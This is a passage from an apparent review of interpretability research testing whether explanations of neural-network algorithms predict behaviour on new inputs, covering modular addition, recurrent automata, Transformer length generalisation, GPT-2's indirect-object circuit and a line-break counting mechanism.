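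The other 5% could still have mattered, so Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's and measured the change in loss, a penalty that grows as the right answer gets less probability. The loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part that the formula leaves out was slightly harming performance. This is better evidence than an ordinary ablation because it tests whether the formula captures what matters in the scores.

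The ablation results agreed with the formula. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

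### Following the algorithm as it forms

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could check when it had appeared during training. They used two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behaviour. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies contribute to the scores, so it falls as the angle algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. It stays low if the network has memorised its answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the angles.

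For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training data. From then until about epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The network was gradually replacing its method for answering the training pairs. The sudden improvement on held-out pairs came only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

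The early phase is a small example of algorithmic generalisation. At epoch 1,400, the network got the training pairs right, but someone who found that it was looking up stored answers could have predicted that it would fail on the held-out pairs.

But Nanda and colleagues could not have used the progress measures to forecast the later improvement, because using them required knowing which five frequencies the finished network would use. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues say they had no general way to predict when the change would come.

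### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks add in another way. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. Both begin by placing the numbers on a circle, but the Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between a and b instead of adding their angles. The midpoint has coordinates

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

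The direction of the midpoint depends on the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference. The angle is half what it should be, so the network has to double it. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t. This suits a feed-forward block with ReLU units, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). No multiplication is necessary. The resulting score for a candidate c is approximately

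|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first doesn't depend on c, so it never changes which answer scores highest at a single frequency. But it can shrink the gaps between scores so much that small errors change which answer is highest. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the midpoint alone cannot distinguish the first pair's sum, 8, from the second's, 10.

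Zhong and colleagues used the modulus 59. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. If a = 30 and b = 1, the difference is 29 steps out of 59, almost half a turn. At frequency 1, the extra factor is |cos(29π/59)|, or about 0.03. At frequency 2, the same 29 steps make almost a full turn, so the two numbers are close together and the factor is |cos(58π/59)|, or about 0.999. A difference of 15 has nearly the reverse effect.

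| a − b | Factor at frequency 1 | Factor at frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 29 | 0.03 | 0.999 |

A network with both frequencies can therefore rely on each one for the pairs where the other is nearly useless, so all its answers may be correct.

This gives a way to distinguish two networks that both add correctly. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer Transformer with one whose attention was fixed, so that it could not use attention to multiply. In a Pizza network, the second factor of the right answer's score is always 1, so the score should depend on the difference a − b, whereas in a Clock network it should not. The scores depended strongly on this difference in the network with fixed attention, but not in the standard one.

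They then reduced each network's number representations to a single circle. The first three circles in the fixed-attention network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. According to the Pizza formula, the first is weakest when the difference between the two numbers being added is 26 or 33, the second when it is 10 or 49, and the third when it is 2 or 57. With one circle left, the fixed-attention network's accuracy did fall to zero at particular differences, while the standard network's accuracy did not vary with the difference.

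The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right with only its first circle and 91.4% with three. The standard network needed only three circles to get every pair right. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores for each isolated circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

The algorithm led to a correct prediction, but about the sizes of scores and the behaviour of damaged networks; the two networks gave the same answers when intact. The Clock description was also incomplete. When the standard network was reduced to one circle, its scores varied with the sum a + b, which the formula does not explain. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the final step of scoring the candidates was imperfect.

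Which algorithm a network learns depends partly on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from none to the normal amount and found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention for the change to occur, and some networks may combine the two algorithms. Many used neither in a clean form. Among the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in clear circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Hwang and Park's symmetries may help explain why circles appear, but they can't explain why a network learns Clock rather than Pizza, because both algorithms start from circles and any network that adds correctly satisfies both laws.

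McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders for moduli with no common factor determine the remainder for their product. For example, a number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must leave 10 when divided by 91. A prime like 113 can't be split into smaller moduli this way, but a unit can still respond when the answer is one of a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. Units with other frequencies respond to other groups, and usually only the right answer belongs to all of them.

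Their theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs for one answer to score clearly above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found roughly this growth in Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention, so the more abstract description supports a prediction about networks with other moduli. However, it leaves out what distinguishes a Clock from a Pizza, including the factor that shows where the Pizza is weak, so predicting how a particular network will fail still requires the more detailed description.

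### Two explanations of permutation networks

The integers under modular addition form what mathematicians call a group, a set of elements with a suitable rule for combining any two of them. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Researchers trained the same kind of network to combine reorderings and came to different conclusions about how it works.

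*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network multiplies matrices. The network represents each reordering a as a square grid of numbers, ρ(a), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) is the matrix for the combined reordering. It then scores each candidate c by multiplying this product by the matrix that undoes c and adding up the diagonal of the result. The correct answer gets the highest score. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

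They had several kinds of evidence. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores of their main network. They could recover the product matrices almost exactly from the network's hidden activations. Removing the directions that encoded the more important family of products raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, while removing the directions that their algorithm did not need did not change the loss. They also found that networks with different random starting weights often learned different families of matrices.

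Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design and found that individual units took the same value for whole sets of reorderings, known as cosets, such as all those that move the first object to the fifth place. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple circuit that tracks whether a reordering is odd or even.

A network could use such sets to check, for example, whether the book that begins in place 1 ends in place 5 after five books are shuffled twice. The first shuffle moves that book to some place, and the second moves a book from some place to place 5. If these two places are the same, the book ends in place 5. A unit can check this by adding two numbers. It assigns 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places for one shuffle and the opposite numbers for the other, so the sum is zero exactly when the places match.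 There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, and together their results determine the final order.

A single ReLU unit does this imperfectly, because it turns negative sums into zero as well. A second unit with the signs reversed can handle those cases. Stander and colleagues therefore expected that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would not hurt performance. In 128 networks, average accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell. Reversing the signs for both reorderings made no difference, but reversing them for only one reduced accuracy to zero. When they removed every unit whose values did not follow a coset pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the networks.

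Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits this explanation. Stander and colleagues show that values that are constant on cosets can produce the same concentration on particular families of matrices. The scores can then match the matrix formula because the network is in effect counting the cosets that the candidate shares with the right answer. But they argue that the matrix explanation does not predict the effect of the absolute value.

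*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) examined both explanations in 100 newly trained networks. All of the networks had both the matrix patterns and the coset patterns, but neither pattern was enough to explain how they got their answers. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU units multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had not specified how large a unit's value must be when the places do not match. If that value were often close to zero, the network would confuse matches with mismatches.

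Wu and colleagues' explanation supplies these values. In it, the matrices move a set of points in space onto one another, which produces both patterns. To compare the explanations, they tried to turn each into a guarantee of a network's accuracy that takes less computation to establish than testing every pair. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee for any network. Theirs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and they claim to understand only about half of them.

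They point out that a failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because the fault may lie in how they turned the explanation into a proof. But they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using cosets and found similar effects. Passing those tests was therefore weak evidence for the coset explanation, although failing them would have been a serious problem for it.

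Wu and colleagues' explanation also accounts for a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned one family of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. According to the explanation, the more common family needs only 25 units, while the other needs 100. This is good evidence for the explanation because Wu and colleagues did not design it to fit that result.

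### Held-out pairs of familiar numbers

Tasks like these have a limited number of possible inputs. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) counts this as an advantage of modular arithmetic, because researchers can check every held-out input exactly. But it also means that the held-out inputs are only partly new. Each number from 0 to 112 appeared about 68 times in Nanda and colleagues' training data, so a test pair such as 40 and 90 is a new combination of familiar numbers.

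The algorithm is also unnecessary for predicting the finished network's answers. Anyone who knows that the network adds correctly can do the sum, and running it on all 12,769 pairs is much easier than working out its algorithm. Knowing the algorithm helps with other questions, such as how far the network scores its answer above the alternatives, or how removing a frequency will affect it. Researchers have found similar circular representations of numbers in large language models, which accept a far wider range of inputs.

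The formula cos(w(a+b−c)) is defined for any numbers a and b, including 113 and 2.5. The network can't take 113 or 2.5 as an input, because its table of numbers has only 113 rows, one for each integer from 0 to 112.

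## Sequences longer than any in training

Researchers can run a network that adds modulo 113 on every pair of numbers it accepts, but they can't run a network that reads strings on every possible string, because strings have no maximum length. A recurrent network trained on strings of up to ten symbols will also process a string of ten thousand. If it handles each new symbol by the same rule, anyone who knows the rule can work out the network's answer for a string of any length.

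The simplest rules of this kind are finite automata. A finite automaton has a limited number of states, one of which is the starting state. Each state has an output, and a table gives the next state for each pair of current state and input symbol. Two states are enough for parity, the task of reporting whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

| Current state | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
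|---|---|---|---|
| even (start) | 0 | even | odd |
| odd | 1 | odd | even |

On `1101`, the automaton moves from "even" to "odd", "even", "even" and "odd", so its output is 1. It stores only its current state, so a long string is no harder than a short one. But checking nested brackets requires a count that can grow without limit, so a finite automaton can do it only up to a fixed depth.

### How a network's states merge

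A recurrent network updates its activations much as an automaton looks up its next state. But activations can vary continuously, so every string could leave the network in a slightly different state. Van Rossem and Saxe wanted to know how a network with so many possible states could come to behave like a two-state automaton.

A network of 100 ReLU units was trained on parity, using all strings of up to ten symbols. To describe the network as an automaton, its activations were recorded after each string. Two strings counted as reaching the same state if their activations differed by less than 1% of the activations' standard deviation.

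If two strings leave the network with exactly the same activations, it will respond in the same way to whatever follows them. This can guarantee that a network that is right on short strings is right on all strings. Suppose the network gets every string of up to ten symbols right, and each string of exactly ten symbols leads to the same activations as some shorter string of the same parity. In a string of eleven symbols, the first ten can then be replaced with that shorter string without changing the final activations or the parity. The result has at most ten symbols, so the network gets the original string right too. The same argument then covers strings of twelve symbols, thirteen and so on.

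Van Rossem and Saxe saw roughly this happen. The network began with few states, because its small starting weights made all its activations similar. It then developed a separate state for every training string, in effect memorising them. Once it fitted the training data, states began to merge. When so many had merged that every further symbol led back to an existing state, the error fell on strings of all lengths at once. The resulting automaton had many more than two states, but a standard procedure that joins states giving the same outputs for all further input reduced it to the two-state automaton for parity.

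Van Rossem and Saxe use continuity to explain why networks merge states, which nothing in the training data directly rewards. Suppose two strings have the same correct answer and the network already gets one of them right. Nearby activations produce similar outputs, so moving the second string's activations closer to the first's will tend to correct the second answer. Gradual training can therefore bring the two states together just by reducing the error.

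Their mathematical theory follows two nearby states and uses these quantities:

- d is the squared distance between the states at the start of training.
- N is the number of continuations that follow both strings in the training data.
- r is the average squared difference between the network's outputs after these continuations, divided by d, also at the start.
- k is how fast the states learn compared with the part of the network that turns states into outputs.
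- t is the average squared difference between the correct outputs for the two strings after the same continuation.

The squared distance at the end of training, D, is then

A = d − N·k·r
D = A/2 + √(A²/4 + N·k·t).

If the correct answers for the two strings ever differ, t is positive, so D is also positive and the states stay separate. If the correct answers are always the same, t is zero, and D is zero whenever A is zero or negative. Two equivalent states therefore merge if N·k·r is larger than d.

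Small starting weights make this easier. Let G, a number below 1, be the factor by which processing one symbol shrinks the distance between states at the start. Then d is proportional to G^m, where m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and r is proportional to G^n, where n is the length of the shortest continuation. The condition becomes

N·G^(n−m) > C,

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design. More training data makes the left side larger, as do smaller starting weights and longer strings. With G = 0.5, for example, strings three symbols longer make it eight times as large.

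The theory implies that only equivalent states will merge, and van Rossem and Saxe found that all 103,460 pairs that merged were equivalent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that has fitted its training data must give different outputs wherever the correct answers differ, so it could hardly have merged states that weren't equivalent.

Two other predictions were riskier. Mergers should begin only above a certain string length, and they did. A sharp boundary should also separate training conditions that allow merging from those that don't. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the size of the starting weights, every network fitted its training set, but accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from chance (50%) to 100%.

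We can't use the theory to calculate this boundary in advance, because C is unknown. The theory predicts which changes to training should help, but finding out how much data is enough still takes experiments. It also covers only states that come close to each other. Many pairs of equivalent long strings never merged, and van Rossem and Saxe suggest that they may never have been close enough.

Similar patterns appeared on tasks defined by randomly generated automata with up to seven states, and in networks with a different activation function. Transformers followed these patterns less closely. In a one-layer Transformer trained on modular subtraction, the attention patterns merged but the hidden activations did not.

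### Extracting an automaton with queries

A network does not always learn the intended automaton. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) presents a way to look for differences between the two. It uses L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for constructing an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question.

The first kind of question is whether the network accepts a particular string, which we can answer by running the network. A network that computes parity correctly classifies the empty string and `0` as even and `1` as odd, so L* sets up two states. Adding a symbol to `1` gives `10`, which is odd, and `11`, which is even. Neither seems to need a third state, so L* proposes the automaton in the table above.

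The second kind of question is whether the proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string and, if not, where they differ. Nobody can check every string, so Weiss and colleagues construct a rougher automaton from the network's activations and compare it with the proposal:

1. They divide the possible activations into regions and treat each region as a state. At first there is only one region.
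2. They search for a string that shows the two automata to be different, and run the network on it.
3. If the proposal from L* is wrong about that string, the string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to add states.
4. If the rough automaton is wrong, they split one of its regions.

They repeat this until the two automata agree or time runs out. Every counterexample is a string on which the network differs from the proposed automaton. But finding none doesn't prove that the network matches the automaton, since both automata could be wrong about the same strings.

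The method worked well on networks that had learned simple tasks. It recovered the right automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. A language here is the set of strings an automaton accepts.

It also exposed networks that only seemed to have learned their task. One was an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over many steps. It was trained to accept strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, each at least once, with any letters scattered among them. The network classified all 20,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the intended automaton. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepted `aca11`, which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

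Someone who stopped after ten seconds would have had a perfect test score and an automaton that matched the task, but would have made a wrong prediction about `aca11`. After 400 seconds, the method produced an automaton with 118 states that matched the network on the whole training set and on over 99.9% of sampled strings at each length. This automaton was much less elegant than the intended rule but predicted the network's behaviour better.

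An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses also had perfect training and test scores, yet it accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. The method found this string within seconds, whereas a random search found no errors in 400 seconds. But the method did not find a good description of the network. The largest automaton it proposed, with 134 states, matched the network on the training strings little better than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned.

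### Taxi routes and forced detours

Researchers have also compared Transformers with the automata underlying their training data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on taxi journeys through Manhattan. Each journey lists a starting point and a destination, followed by a compass direction for each move and an end marker. The automaton that generates valid journeys has a state for each combination of current intersection and destination. With 4,580 intersections, that makes about 21 million states.

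A model that has learned almost nothing about a game can still pass the obvious test, which is whether its next move is always legal. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the discs, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

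They therefore used two tests based on a theorem about automata. Two states are different if some continuation is valid from one but not from the other, and that continuation may be many moves long. The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are valid after one route but not the other. The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both.

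Vafa and colleagues trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks. On journeys they had not seen, all three models produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. A linear classifier could usually identify the current intersection from the models' activations. The researchers then introduced detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the model's chosen move with a random legal move from which the destination could still be reached.

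| Training routes | Intersection read correctly | Compression score | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours | Valid, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

In the 1% column, about a third of the first model's journeys failed. The shortest routes in the training data averaged a little under 40 moves, and with a 1% chance of replacement at each move, only about a third of journeys of that length would include a replaced move. This rough calculation suggests that a single unexpected move was often enough to make a journey fail.

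The first model's activations contained its location, so a researcher who examined them might have predicted that it would cope with detours. But this did not ensure that the model could use the location after an unusual route. The compression score was a better indicator of trouble with detours, though with only three models the comparison is limited. A model with a mediocre score can also still perform well. The random-walk model treated equivalent routes differently about half the time, yet it produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of all moves were forced.

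Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The result contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Occasional random errors in following a correct map therefore do not fully explain the model's mistakes.

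A model with a correct map might also fail some of these tests because it plans badly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) addresses this by testing only continuations that don't require planning further ahead than in training. In its experiments, adding layers to a Transformer substantially improved performance on the taxi task, while making the layers wider hardly helped. This makes sense if the hard part is updating a location repeatedly, since each update may need the result of the one before.

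*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) looks more closely at how detours cause failures. It tested the model on 10,000 journeys with a 75% chance at each step of forcing the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability. The model reached its destination and stopped there in 63.6% of journeys, made an illegal move in 25.6%, and stopped in the wrong place in the rest. A single forced move did not immediately disrupt the model's internal record of its position, but many together led to long, unlikely journeys far from the destination, where the model updated that record more weakly. Journeys recovered when the researchers edited the record. This explains the failures better than saying that the routes were unfamiliar, because it identifies which variable goes wrong and under what conditions.

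### Which tasks Transformers can extend

The taxi journeys were all shorter than 100 moves, so the models failed on unusual routes rather than on unusually long ones. Length also causes problems for Transformers, which have a fixed number of layers and so can't simply move through an automaton's states one symbol at a time, as a recurrent network can.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposes a way to predict which tasks a Transformer will learn to do correctly on sequences longer than any in training, an ability called length generalisation. It uses a small programming language, RASP-L, whose operations are meant to be easy for a Transformer to learn. A RASP-L program takes a sequence of any length and returns one of the same length. It can't contain branches or loops, so it performs the same number of operations on ten symbols as on ten thousand. The conjecture is that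 Transformers are likely to show length generalisation on a task if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length.

A small change in a copying task can change which rules will solve it. Suppose a network has to copy a sequence in which no symbol occurs twice. If it has just written `k`, it can find `k` in the original and write the symbol that follows. This rule works at any length. But if the original contains both `kb` and `kc`, finding `k` isn't enough to determine whether to write `b` or `c`, so the network would have to keep track of its place in some other way.

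The conjecture therefore predicts success when symbols do not repeat, but makes no such prediction for sequences with repeats unless someone finds another short program. Experiments were consistent with this. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that Transformers readily generalised to longer sequences when copying without repeats, counting, sorting or finding the most common symbol. The Transformers struggled with ordinary copying, addition and parity, for which nobody knew a RASP-L program.

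Parity might be hard because of how attention measures the number of ones. An attention head can calculate the share of ones in a string by spreading its attention evenly. One more 1 changes that share by 0.1 in a string of ten symbols but by only 0.001 in a string of 1,000, and the correct answer switches each time. Nothing ensures that a network that has learned where the answer switches in short strings will switch in the right places in long ones.

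A weakness of the conjecture is that a person has to find the program. If nobody has found one, either the task may be unsuitable for Transformers or people may not have looked hard enough. Even if a program exists, a network may not learn it, because another program may fit the training data equally well, as with the two bracket rules.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that length generalisation is possible on a wide family of problems for one type of Transformer. In this type, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and training sets a separate list of numbers to mark each position. They tested the theory on a range of algorithmic tasks and formal languages, and it predicted both successes and failures.

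Researchers have also used the conjecture to make hard tasks easier. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* describes how this produced the first Transformers trained from scratch to show strong length generalisation on parity and addition. A different format might help with parity because, if a network writes down the running answer after every symbol, each new answer depends only on the previous answer and the next symbol.

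*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* changes the network instead. It gives RASP-L solutions to copying, parity and addition that repeat a short program as many times as the problem requires. A looped Transformer can similarly pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems. These networks generalised to longer inputs better than the alternatives the paper compared them with.

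All these predictions come from the task and the network's design, so researchers can make them before training a model. But two networks with the same design and task get the same prediction, even if different random starting weights led them to learn different algorithms. If one of them fails on some strings, the prediction can't be used to identify which ones. That requires a description of the particular network, such as the 118-state automaton that Weiss and colleagues extracted.

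### From long tests to exact algorithms

Van Rossem and Saxe tested their parity network on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. Their analysis of its states suggests that it had become an exact parity automaton. However, the argument that it would work on strings of any length requires strings that lead to the same automaton state to produce exactly the same activations, and they counted states as the same if their activations were very close.

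Small differences between a network's activations matter if they grow. Suppose two strings lead to activations that differ by 1% of a standard deviation, and each further symbol multiplies the difference by 1.001. After 1,000 symbols, the difference will still be under 3% of a standard deviation. After 5,000, it will be almost 150%, which could easily change the answer, and a test on strings of 1,000 symbols would not have revealed the problem. The problem does not arise if each symbol shrinks the difference, so it is important to find out whether the network grows or shrinks small differences.

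Because computer arithmetic has limited precision, a network with 100 units that stores each activation in 32 bits can have at most 2^3200 different patterns of activations. It is therefore a finite automaton, though it may not be the one for parity. This sometimes makes it possible to predict its answers exactly. If the activations after 500 ones are identical in every digit to those after 498 ones, the network will alternate between the same two patterns for as long as the ones continue. Checking its answers for those two patterns then shows how it will answer every longer string of ones. Strings that mix zeros and ones need a separate argument.

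Limited numerical precision can also make a correct method fail. Consider a Transformer that calculates the share of ones in a string to decide whether they are the majority. In a string of 10,000 symbols with 5,001 ones, the share is 0.5001. In the standard 16-bit format, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.5005, so the computer rounds 0.5001 to 0.5 and the network can't detect the majority. The same network could give the right answer for every string of 1,000 symbols.

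A string can also be unusual in ways other than length. A parity network has to remember its state through any run of zeros, but long runs are very rare in random strings. Only about one in 200 million random strings of 10,000 symbols contains 40 zeros in a row. A network that forgot its state after 40 zeros would pass almost any test on random strings of that length, but would fail on a single 1 followed by 40 zeros. Someone who suspected this could give the network a 1 and then zeros, and watch whether its activations settled or kept drifting towards those for "even".

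## Explanations of language models carried over to new inputs

Most of the networks described so far learned a single task from data made for that task. Language models learn from many kinds of text, but researchers usually explain their behaviour on one narrow kind of sentence. A component that does one job in those sentences may do a different job in other text, or other components may do the original job there. So researchers need to test separately whether a language model uses the same algorithm on new inputs.

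### Choosing between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues propose that the model works as follows:

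1. It finds all the names so far: Mary, John and John.
2. It removes every name that occurs more than once, here John.
3. It outputs the name that remains.

They traced this algorithm to a circuit of 26 heads. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. At the end of the sentence, inhibition heads collect this record and pass it to the name mover heads, which copy whatever name they attend to. The record makes the name mover heads attend less to "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

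On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the recipient's name a higher probability than the giver's 99.3% of the time. This comparison ignores every other word the model might write. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the model's failures on the task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

To test the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three different names. These averages preserve the grammar but not the information about which name was repeated. The isolated circuit kept 87% of the model's margin, which is the log probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. But in a targeted search, they found sets of heads whose removal affected the isolated circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit was incomplete even on the sentences it was tested on.

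The algorithm suggests that repeating both names would confuse the model. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. Wang and colleagues therefore used their explanation to find inputs that made the model less reliable, though they admit that someone could have thought of these inputs without it.

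Taken literally, however, the algorithm removes every repeated name, so the model would have nothing left to output when both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 200 prompts of each kind, including some that named the recipient three times.

| Times the prompt names the recipient | Times it names the giver | Margin of the full model | Margin of the isolated circuit |
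|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The model still favoured the right name. Its average margins correspond to odds of about 33 to 1 on the original prompts, 8 to 1 when both names occurred twice and 3 to 1 when the recipient occurred three times. The isolated circuit did better than the full model on the new prompts, although the algorithm attributed to it should have failed on them.

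Nainani and colleagues found that the circuit succeeds because of how researchers isolate it. The original prompts repeat only the giver's name, so the circuit includes connections that detect a repetition at the second "John" but none that detect one at the second "Mary". Researchers replace everything outside the circuit with averages, so the isolated circuit can't detect that "Mary" is repeated and always suppresses the giver's name. The full model does detect it, which is why its margin shrinks.

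The circuit then found in the full model on the new prompts contained the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original connections, plus ten more for each extra occurrence of the recipient's name. With the added connections, the circuit's margin fell to 1.62 for two occurrences and 0.97 for three. The circuit was therefore worse at the task, but it explained the full model better because its behaviour was much closer to the model's.

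The model kept using the same components, but the three-step algorithm left out how they behave when both names are repeated. The inhibition heads lower the attention that a name receives, which is weaker than the "remove" in the algorithm, and they can do this to both names by different amounts. Some of these heads attended mostly to the giver's second occurrence even when the recipient was also repeated. The model also did better when the recipient came first in the prompt, and one early head attended far more to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues leave a full account of the model's choice between the names to future work.

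In a more cautious version of the algorithm, each repetition lowers a name's score. This version correctly predicts that repeating the recipient's name narrows the margin, but it can't predict whether the right name stays ahead, because that depends on how much each repetition lowers the score. Predicting the answer requires measuring those effects, which isn't possible for the recipient's name with the original prompts because they never repeat it.

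### An illusion for a model that counts characters

A language model receives text as a series of numbered chunks called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It can learn to break lines in fixed-width text without receiving an image of the page. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

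In one of their examples, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". It already has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues found that it decides this in four stages:

1. Early attention heads estimate the number of characters since the last line break. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to that line break. Later it spreads its attention over recent tokens. This pattern shows roughly how many tokens have gone by, and the heads allow about four characters for each, with a correction for long and short tokens.
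2. Heads also count the characters between earlier line breaks, which gives the width of the text.
3. Other heads, called boundary heads, compare the count with the width. Each one attends strongly to the previous line break when the count is a certain amount below the width.
4. The model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write, and breaks the line if the word won't fit.

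The model represents each count as a point on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and each width as a point on another curve. A boundary head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. A single head would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model uses several heads with different offsets.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by replacing the model's representation of 42 characters with representations of other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six-dimensional space greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

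The researchers then tried to construct an input that would make the model miscount, by examining what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, the characters `@@` mark the start of a section, and a programmer might want to count a line's length from there. Some heads that usually attend from one line break to the previous one attended to `@@` instead in these records. If they did the same in ordinary prose, inserting `@@` should disturb the count.

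The model originally gave the line break a probability of 0.79, but inserting `@@` into the sentence about aluminium, without changing the length of the line, substantially disrupted this prediction. The heads now attended to `@@` as well as to the previous line break, as Gurnee and colleagues had expected. The characters also misled the model when a prompt explicitly asked it to compare two lengths. If the text after `@@` was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative as the shorter one. This fits the idea that the heads partly restart their count at `@@`.

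To test whether any odd pair of characters would have this effect, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different pairs at the same positions. Most changed the probability of a line break moderately but left it the most likely next token. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these were pairs used in code or as separators, such as `>>` and `}}`. Pairs that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from its usual target tended to have larger effects.

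This is a good example of algorithmic generalisation because Gurnee and colleagues predicted a surprising mistake and the reason for it. However, they predicted only that `@@` would disrupt the line break, not by how much, and they found the other disruptive pairs by trying many. The prediction also depended on studying how the heads behave outside the original task. An explanation based only on wrapped prose would have described these heads as attending to line breaks, and would have given no reason to expect `@@` to cause a mistake.

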